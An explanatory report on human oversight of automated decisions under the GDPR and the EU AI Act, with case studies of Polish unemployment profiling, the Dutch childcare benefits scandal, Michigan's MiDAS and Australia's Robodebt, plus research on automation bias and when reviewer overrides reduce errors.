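The Council's drafts kept a looser reading of the contract exception. The Working Party had taken "necessary" to mean that an organisation can't rely on this exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. A human decision will often be such a method. Under the preamble in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should use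 the least intrusive. The organisation then has to compare automated methods only with each other, and no longer with a human decision.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has its own position, which he expected in February. Reaching one may be difficult, since the privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy in its *Ranking*. As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original wording.

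Both reforms would weaken the incentive to employ a token reviewer, largely by relaxing the restriction. An organisation that may automate openly has less reason to disguise the fact. Some incentive would remain, because an organisation whose reviewer passes as meaningful does not have to provide a human on request. As the law permits more automation, people's protection depends more on that human intervention after the decision.

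### Asking for a human afterwards

Under the Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer at this later stage should be able to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the affected person supplies. This new information is the main advantage over review beforehand. For example, an applicant can point out that a recorded debt belongs to someone else, which a clerk looking at the score would have no reason to suspect.

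But people must first realise that software made the decision, then find out what went wrong and argue their case, often when they have already lost out on the loan or the job. Enforcing data protection rights can take years. OQ complained in October 2018 to the regulator, which rejected the complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and the case then went back to the German court. She was seeking access to her data and erasure, but someone who asks for human intervention and gets no proper answer has to use the same regulators and courts.

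Organised groups are better placed to bear these costs. A trade union backed the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, and *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports on the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers. The Commission's proposal would have let organisations treat such requests as abusive if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data, which might well include preparing a case over a lost account. The Council of the EU's narrower May draft requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples of abuse still include requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer facing a lawsuit could be tempted to interpret too broadly.

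Little is known about how often human intervention changes the outcome. The GDPR doesn't oblige organisations to publish how many people ask for it or how many decisions they reverse, so there is no official count for the EU. A high reversal rate could also make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Suppose the lender's software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty people ask for a human review, including 20 who were wrongly rejected, and the reviewer reverses those 20 refusals. The lender could report that it reverses 40 percent of the refusals it reviews, but 80 of the 100 wrong refusals would stand because those applicants never asked for a review.

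## What does the EU AI Act's human oversight article require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, whether a system makes decisions or only advises on them. Adding a genuine human reviewer to a decision takes an organisation outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but does not exempt it from Article 14.

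High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as machines or medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, public benefits, asylum and criminal justice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a screening tool to a welfare agency is the provider, and the agency is the deployer.

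### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the official text as of 27 July 2026, in five paragraphs.

The article's first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not require a person to approve each output, so the overseer may be either "in the loop" or "on the loop", in Baum and Laux's terms.

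Under the second paragraph, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from normal use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't offer oversight as a substitute for an accurate system.

The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the software to hide its recommendation until the caseworker has recorded an opinion, or specify a daily limit on how many files each caseworker reviews, which the deployer would enforce.

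The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

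The last two abilities can belong to different people. A caseworker may be able to override a wrong score but have no authority to switch the tool off for the whole agency.

The fifth paragraph adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses one false match in five, two who judge independently will both miss only one in 25, but the pair will still miss one in five if the second sees the first's answer and just agrees.

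EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check if legislators consider it disproportionate. The exception covers settings where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. In the 2024 text, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, they must tell those people that it is being used.

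Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover several of Wagner's criteria for quasi-automation, including qualification, support, access to information and the authority to change a result. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have. "Necessary support" could be read to include time, but an agency that gives trained staff twelve seconds per case would probably argue that it doesn't.

### How this differs from data protection law

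| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | High-risk AI systems, including those that only advise |
| Binds | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider and the deployer |
| Effect of a genuine reviewer | The restriction no longer applies | The duties remain, and the oversight must be effective |
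| Right to ask for a human | Yes, under the main exceptions | None in these two articles |

The lender would therefore gain little under the AI Act from having a clerk confirm each refusal in ten seconds. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Human oversight is a condition for using a high-risk system lawfully.

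An exemption in the Act could weaken its human oversight requirement. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers systems that look for patterns in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that officials may defer to such a system anyway, and that providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. Exempt systems fall outside Article 14, which contains the Act's only safeguard against automation bias. However, the 2024 text always treats an Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk, which should catch most risk scores about people.

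Complying with either the AI Act or the GDPR doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. A bank might train its loan officers and warn them about automation bias, as the AI Act requires. If the officers still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the CJEU could consider the decisions solely automated under its SCHUFA reasoning. Laux and Ruschemeier make this point and add that SCHUFA's scoring system probably isn't an "AI system" as the Act defines it, so Article 14 may not apply to it.

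### No threshold for "effective"

In the earlier example, a reviewer's 60 overrides cut an agency's wrong decisions from 100 to 80. Article 14 doesn't specify whether such oversight is effective. A regulator could call it effective because it reduced errors, or ineffective because 60 of the original errors survived.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that some vagueness is useful in a law that covers so many kinds of system, but they warn of legal uncertainty. Courts will have to judge whether a particular arrangement is effective, and without a comprehensible definition, lower courts in different countries may reach different answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with such requirements. An inspector can more easily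 check that a stop button works than that the person next to it will notice when to press it.

In some cases nobody agrees on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which a hiring system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The provider's fairness threshold requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the system fails. But one more invitation to a woman would have removed the difference, and an overseer might reasonably decide that the process was fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios, so it doesn't settle the matter either. A regulator can't easily accuse this overseer of deferring to the system when the correct answer is in dispute.

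An article on autonomous vehicles published by Lisbon Public Law makes a stronger criticism. It takes "effectively overseen" to mean essentially "constantly supervised", which decades of research on complacency suggest people can't do. That reading seems too strict, since Article 14 doesn't require someone to watch at every moment and its third paragraph ties oversight to risk and context. The criticism does apply to systems that can cause harm within seconds, because checking their output later wouldn't prevent the harm.

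### Being aware of a bias

The wording on automation bias is weaker than the rest of the list. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will think a warning in the manual is enough. Studies have linked automation bias to factors including tiredness, workload, task complexity, interface design and whether reviewers must answer for their decisions. A reviewer who has read the warning may still be tired and overworked.

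Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the duty more strictly. They argue that providers must take measures that make the bias less likely, and must check whether those measures work, because the first paragraph requires effective oversight. This is a plausible reading of the article as a whole, but no court has confirmed it, and a provider could reply that the legislators would have written "reduce" if they had meant to require a reduction.

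The Act also names only one bias, automation bias, and Article 14 does not mention the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. A provider anxious to comply could show reviewers so many warnings about the system's reliability that they reject correct recommendations too. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people who lose a benefit or a job because of them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have made this choice because they value human autonomy, and so are more willing to tolerate reviewers wrongly overriding a system than wrongly following it. But they found almost nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain the choice. The reference to automation bias was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021.

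### Who answers for a failure

The Act explicitly gives the provider a duty concerning automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes. Suppose the company behind the welfare agency's screening tool writes in its instructions that a reviewer needs five minutes per case. The agency gives each reviewer 200 cases a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at that pace. When the reviewers miss errors, the agency can blame a confusing interface and the company can blame the workload. The company has a good argument, since Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the company had written only that reviewers should "take adequate time", the agency could more easily defend its staffing, because the 2024 text leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

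Dividing the duties makes sense, since a software company can't set an agency's caseloads, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this interpretation plausible but don't claim that the text requires it.

It is also hard to prove that a reviewer deferred to the machine. One wrong approval is not enough, because people also make mistakes unaided. Establishing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting an agency's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will depend on experts who examine the working conditions and the records, including the time stamps on decisions. An expert could cite, for example, logs of a reviewer approving hundreds of files at five-second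 intervals.

### Can standards and guidance supply the tests?

Defenders of the Act can reply that a law for hospitals, banks and border posts shouldn't contain detailed tests, and that technical standards will provide them. If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But Sterz and colleagues point out that in a dispute, courts would still have to examine whether the oversight was effective.

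The relevant standard is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the English version in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October. The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, which also counts against the view that Article 14 always requires constant supervision. It has clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time human intervention isn't technically possible. For biometric identification, it covers ways to keep reviewers independent of each other and to prevent the system from releasing unreviewed matches.

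The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the Act's wording. However, the draft covers automation bias in less than a page, which is probably too little space to specify suitable tests and pass marks for systems as different as a medical scanner and a credit score. Laux and Ruschemeier wanted standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements would develop with the evidence. They thought testing every oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but expected little willingness to bear the cost.

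They also warned that industry could capture the standards process. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because whoever writes the test for "effective" will in practice decide how much oversight costs.

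Official guidance has so far focused on other matters. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that separate guidelines would cover compliance with the high-risk obligations.

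A draft questionnaire that the European Commission published on 16 November may be more useful for oversight (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Certain deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it and send the results to the authority that supervises the market. Under Article 27 of the 2024 text, the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight. A regulator could compare that description with the agency's logs and staffing. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

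Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has issued a non-binding guide to Article 14. In one example, an insulin pump's faulty sensor leads the AI system to propose the wrong dose, and no doctor checks the prescription. The guide presents the missing doctor as the failure. But a doctor who saw only the false reading and the proposed dose might still approve the dose, since it could look right for that reading. Effective oversight would require some independent sign that the sensor had failed. The guide also lists "forced error" among its measures, which appears to mean planting known faults to see whether overseers catch them.

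Under the 2024 text, regulators will be able to fine providers and deployers up to €15 million, or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaching their duties. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so the threat may be weaker for a welfare agency than for a bank.

### The timetable

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble explains that they were postponed because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

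Lawmakers amended the Act within a year of Laux and Ruschemeier's 2025 prediction that they were unlikely to do so soon, but they left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. They also weakened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies where other EU product law gives at least equivalent protection.

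Systems already in use have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant cut-off, further units of the same model are exempt from the new duties as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Court rulings on what "effective" means could take longer still. In OQ's dispute with SCHUFA, just over five years passed between her complaint and the CJEU's judgment. At that pace, a case begun in December 2027 would reach judgment in early 2033.

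## What happened in public programmes with and without human review?

Courts may not interpret Article 14 for years, but several governments have already run automated programmes on large numbers of people, with varying amounts of human review. In Poland, a counsellor could correct any result. Dutch officials examined the benefit claims that a model rated risky. Michigan used software to accuse thousands of people of fraud without any human check, though staff had some part in other cases. Australia removed staff from checks they used to carry out.

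### Poland: profiling the unemployed

From May 2014, Polish job centres sorted everyone who registered as unemployed into one of three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the tool, which had 24 questions, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Software used existing records to answer eight of them, including age, sex and time out of work. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered answers to the other sixteen. Most answers earned points, and the totals determined the profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, and people in profile I for a narrower range. Job centres had very little to offer people in profile III, who made up about a third of the unemployed.

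The counsellor was supposed to make the final decision, as the government told the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, when it later proposed to repeal the system. But Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (2018) noted that the law never settled whether staff could correct the computer's result. Only the ministry's working tools, including a handbook for staff, allowed corrections, and counsellors had to justify each one in detail.

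According to ministry figures from 2015, counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, or about one in 170. Later counts were higher but stayed below 4 percent. Almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it.

Counsellors' working conditions explain much of their reluctance to change a profile. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds per question. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type in a justification, and a message highlighted in green warned that the software recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned the decision. *How Context Matters*, a later article on the same tool, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation,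 professionalism and technology as well as to the limits of human thinking, which have been the main focus of research on over-reliance.

The override rate understates the counsellors' influence, though, because they also chose which answers to enter. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe such practices as ways of working around the system without openly correcting it. These practices could hurt an unemployed person as easily as help one, and the person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

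The main harm was that people in profile III lost access to most support. Over the whole life of the programme, internship referrals made up 9.9 percent of the help that job centres gave people in profile II and 0.8 percent of the help they gave people in profile III (Flaszyńska 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*). Some of that difference might exist under any sensible system, because people in profile III were further from being ready to work. A few even wanted to be in profile III. Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire circulated online and some people gave answers that would make the job centre lose interest in them. But AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system could lead to discrimination, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

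The law never defined which profile a person should be in, so nobody can say how many people were put in the wrong one. The ministry had not built the formula to predict who would find work. Its internal documents show that it adjusted the scoring until about 60 percent of people fell into profile II and 20 percent into each of the others. In 2015 it changed the target to 70 percent for profile II and 15 percent for each of the others, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10 percent of the unemployed. By that estimate, this one change affected a far larger share of people than the counsellors' overrides did.

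The ministry kept the formula secret. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, requested it under freedom of information law and had to go to court to get it. Poland's human rights commissioner then challenged the system's legal basis. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation. It ruled that Parliament should have specified in a statute what personal data the job centres could use.

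The same judgment upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. According to the full text of the Tribunal's judgment, the minister had argued that an appeal body would have to assess a conversation that nobody had recorded. The judges therefore decided the case on parliament's control over personal data, and they left the counsellors' low override rate out of their ruling. They raised automation only in the separate order, which urged parliament to regulate it.

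Job centres were also unhappy with the system. In 2016 the ministry surveyed 327 of them, and 44.6 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better. About 80 percent wanted the rules changed. Offices criticised the tool when surveyed, even though their staff almost never overrode it in individual cases. Poland abolished profiling in June 2019.

### The Netherlands: childcare benefits

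The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for review. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, note that the model used nationality to predict risk. They also tested Dutch civil servants' use of algorithmic advice soon after the childcare benefits scandal broke.

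The official was supposed to examine the file, ask the parents for evidence and decide whether they qualified. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why the model had rated an application as risky. They could check the paperwork but couldn't judge whether the rating had any basis.

Careful checking did not necessarily protect the parents either. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a small irregularity could cost a family its entire benefit for the year. If a family received €10,000 but could not prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share of the childcare costs, a conscientious official would find the gap and demand the whole €10,000 back.

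Reviewers could also pass on the model's bias without making any mistakes. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 families, with small irregularities in 20 percent of the files. If the model sends 100 families from the first group to review and 200 from the second, accurate reviewers will penalise 20 families in the first group and 40 in the second. They see only the files they receive, so they can't tell from their work that the model selected families from the second group at twice the rate.

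The model was only one cause of the scandal. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. Officials did much of that damage on their own initiative, which is a reason not to treat human judgment as the safe alternative to an algorithm.

The decisions affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had to repay sums they could not afford. Some lost their homes. Parents and their lawyers fought the decisions for years, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, together with a few members of parliament, then forced the disclosure of more facts. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry reported that December, and the government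 resigned a month later.

The inquiry also blamed the administrative courts. For years, until October 2019, the highest of these courts upheld the harsh all-or-nothing reading, even though its judges had far more time, training and independence than a benefits official and parents could put their side to them.

### Michigan: automated fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan system mentioned earlier, began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. The state was short of money. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) notes that the unemployment agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. State officials promoted the system as a way to save money and root out fraud.

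The software compared employers' and claimants' records and flagged possible fraud. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, people had 10 days to answer a questionnaire in their online mailbox. The agency then informed them by letter that it had charged them with fraud, and they had 30 days to appeal before it began taking their wages and tax refunds.

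In many cases no human had any role before the money was taken. Others had "some level of staff involvement", which the agency did not define in its public statement. It seems to have had trouble counting the cases with staff involvement. In May 2017 it put them at about 28,000 out of roughly 50,000, but Undark reports that it later acknowledged that most cases had run from start to finish without human review.

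Government Technology reported that the state unemployment agency has admitted that its fully automated process falsely accused about 20,000 people. Some of the cases went back to 2007, so people had to account for weeks of work from years earlier. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars. According to the Ford School, the wait for a settlement lasted nearly nine years.

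Claimants and their lawyers drew attention to the problem. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. FOX 17 ran a series of reports, and the state's auditor general found that the agency had not properly explained its accusations to people. In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and had trained staff make them instead. It then began to re-examine the old cases.

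### What Michigan's error rates can show

The re-examination produced the two figures that writers often use to defend human review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 percent of the findings in the first batch, part of a total of 53,633, were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to determinations made by the computer. For cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had so far reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings it had reviewed, or 47.5 percent. This interim rate is close to the 44 percent that Crootof and colleagues cite.

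The figures cover only cases that ended in a finding of fraud and leave out everyone whom staff cleared, so they don't show that human involvement halved the error rate. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, 930 of them wrongly. Without review, 93 percent of the findings are wrong. To reduce that to 47.5 percent while keeping the 70 correct findings, staff would have to clear about 867 of the 930 innocent people. The agency's own list of reasons for its reversals makes such a high success rate hard to believe.

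| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Could staff have avoided the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Yes, by rejecting the agency's method |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Perhaps, by reaching the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Only by waiting |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Yes, by checking the benefit paid |
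| The state's hearing system returned the case | 0.5% | Unclear |

The agency averaged a claimant's earnings for a quarter over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, could report everything honestly and still appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Averaging accounted for nearly 5,000 of the reversals in cases that staff had handled, so staff involvement did not stop the agency from applying a bad method thousands of times.

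A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that staff handled different cases from the start. For example, the agency may have involved staff more often when a claimant had answered the questionnaire, and those files would have contained better evidence. Staff probably did prevent some errors, but it is impossible to tell how many from the two rates alone.

Some claimants whose findings were reversed may still have broken the rules. The agency reversed the averaging cases whenever the employer didn't supply a weekly breakdown of wages, which happened often. The 47.5 percent is therefore best read as the share of findings that the agency could not support with proper evidence.

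Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a similar error rate of 92 percent, based on appeals, only 8 percent of which upheld the fraud finding. But people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, so this rate doesn't apply to everyone the system accused.

### Australia: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake over a longer period. From 2015, the department that paid social security benefits compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

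Staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask the person or the employer for payslips that would show when the person had worked. The new scheme removed most of this work. It sent people letters asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or no longer had their payslips, it used the average to calculate a debt. By early 2017 the department was starting about 20,000 of these reviews a week, roughly as many as it had once carried out in a year.

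The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Its 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt is strong evidence that human review can be useful. An officer who obtained the payslips would have seen that most of these debts were wrong or unproven. Manual checks also limited the damage because they were slow, a role Crootof and colleagues call friction. A department that can investigate only 20,000 people a year can't send false demands to hundreds of thousands before anyone stops it.

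The officers were useful because they collected evidence. Before Robodebt, officers had sometimes used averaging too, and an officer who averages someone's income produces the same false debt as the software. The department later gave people more help from staff but kept using averages until November 2019.

Some reviewers did identify the fault. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside individual debts because an average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Each decision helped only one person. The department did not change its method, nor did it appeal those decisions, which could have led to a ruling that applied to the whole scheme.

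Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging lacked a legal basis. Recipients, journalists and legal aid lawyers publicised the errors from late 2016. The government conceded the legal point only when Deanna Amato, a recipient, took her case to the Federal Court, which declared in November 2019 that her debt was invalid.

### Errors above the reviewer's level

In all four countries, the worst errors came from decisions that reviewers had not made and could not change. Polish ministry officials fixed the proportion of people in each profile in advance. Dutch managers approved a model that used nationality, and the tax authority's reading of the law turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Michigan and Australia both averaged income in a way that could make honest people look like cheats. These cases fit well with Bovens and Zouridis's account of system-level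 bureaucracy, in which designers hold the power that caseworkers once had, although ministers and senior officials made many of the crucial choices themselves.

Financial and political pressure discouraged the correction of automated decisions. Michigan's agency was recovering from a huge debt, and the Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt in its budget. Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher approach to benefit fraud. Polish job centres could not afford to help everyone, so moving a person out of profile III would have increased demand for scarce programmes. A reviewer who overrode the system would often have undermined the purpose for which superiors had introduced it.

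A bad rule is also hard to recognise from a single case. A clerk in Michigan who saw averaged wages in every file could reasonably assume that this was how the agency worked. The fault becomes obvious when someone compares many cases or asks whether the law permits the method. Auditors, judges, journalists and lawyers with many clients are better placed to do that, and in all four countries people like these exposed the problem.

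These four notorious cases can't show how often human review fails, because a programme becomes a scandal only when its internal checks have failed. If a caseworker had persuaded an agency to drop a faulty rule in its first month, there would have been no inquiry. Outside scrutiny can also take a long time. Robodebt ran for about four years before the Federal Court ruled on it, and Polish job centres profiled people for five years.

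## Do reviewers notice when the algorithm is wrong?

Reviewers with the authority to change a result are more likely to correct errors in single cases than to correct faulty rules. But overriding a correct result adds an error, so catching some errors isn't enough to make review worthwhile.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an algorithm errs in a share *e* of its cases. A reviewer overturns a share *h* of those errors and a share *f* of the correct outputs. Review lowers the total number of errors only if

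*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer fixes an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer creates one.

In 10,000 yes-or-no cases with *e* = 5%, *h* = 30% and *f* = 4%, the algorithm gets 500 wrong and 9,500 right. The reviewer fixes 150 errors (30 percent of 500) but creates 380 (4 percent of 9,500), so the total rises from 500 to 730, even though the reviewer is more than seven times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. To reduce the total with an algorithm this accurate, the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. At *h* = 30%, that means overturning fewer than 1.6 percent of the correct outputs.

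This reviewer overrides the algorithm 530 times, close to the 500 errors the algorithm made, but only 28 percent of the overrides are correct. An auditor who compared only the two totals would miss this. In yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct. An agency can estimate that share by checking a sample of overrides, without knowing *e*, *h* or *f*.

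The same reviewer would help if the algorithm were less accurate. If *e* were 20 percent, the reviewer would fix 600 errors and create 320, reducing the total from 2,000 to 1,720. The reviewer fixes more errors than they create when *e* is above about 12 percent.

The calculation assumes that every case has a correct answer, that reversing a wrong output gives that answer, and that *h* and *f* stay the same whatever the algorithm's error rate. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is often false. In the first example, review would still be worthwhile if the errors it fixed were, on average, more than about 2.5 times as harmful as the ones it created. That is possible if, say, the reviewer only checks refusals of a benefit, because upholding a wrong refusal may leave a family without income, while overturning a correct one costs the agency some money.

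Telling reviewers to be more sceptical tends to raise both *h* and *f*. To raise *h* alone, reviewers need information to tell wrong outputs from right ones, such as a document the algorithm never saw or a scan it misread.

### Why checking is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Attention fades when little happens, and operators who no longer do a task gradually lose the skill to judge it. Bainbridge also noticed that if an organisation uses a computer because it decides better than people do, the person checking it has no obvious basis for preferring their own answer. This problem applies to offices as much as factories.

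Experiments on automation bias began with cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simplified flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without it (errors of omission). They also often followed its wrong instructions despite contradictory readings from other instruments (errors of commission). In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them.

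These classic findings come mostly from fields such as aviation, where reliable automation is routine, so they may not carry over to a caseworker with a new and controversial risk score. But *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) supports one of their less intuitive implications, that a more accurate system earns more trust, which makes users less likely to check it. In the break-even condition, *h* may therefore fall as *e* falls, just when the reviewer needs to be more discriminating. Automation bias also becomes more likely when an output is difficult to verify.

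### Reviewers who ignored the advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in public administration and did not find it. They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board and having to decide which of three new teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst assessment, so participants had to choose which evidence to follow. About half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

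| Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher: algorithm's score | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher: consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government, and followed the algorithm significantly less than the consultants. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could also be due to chance.

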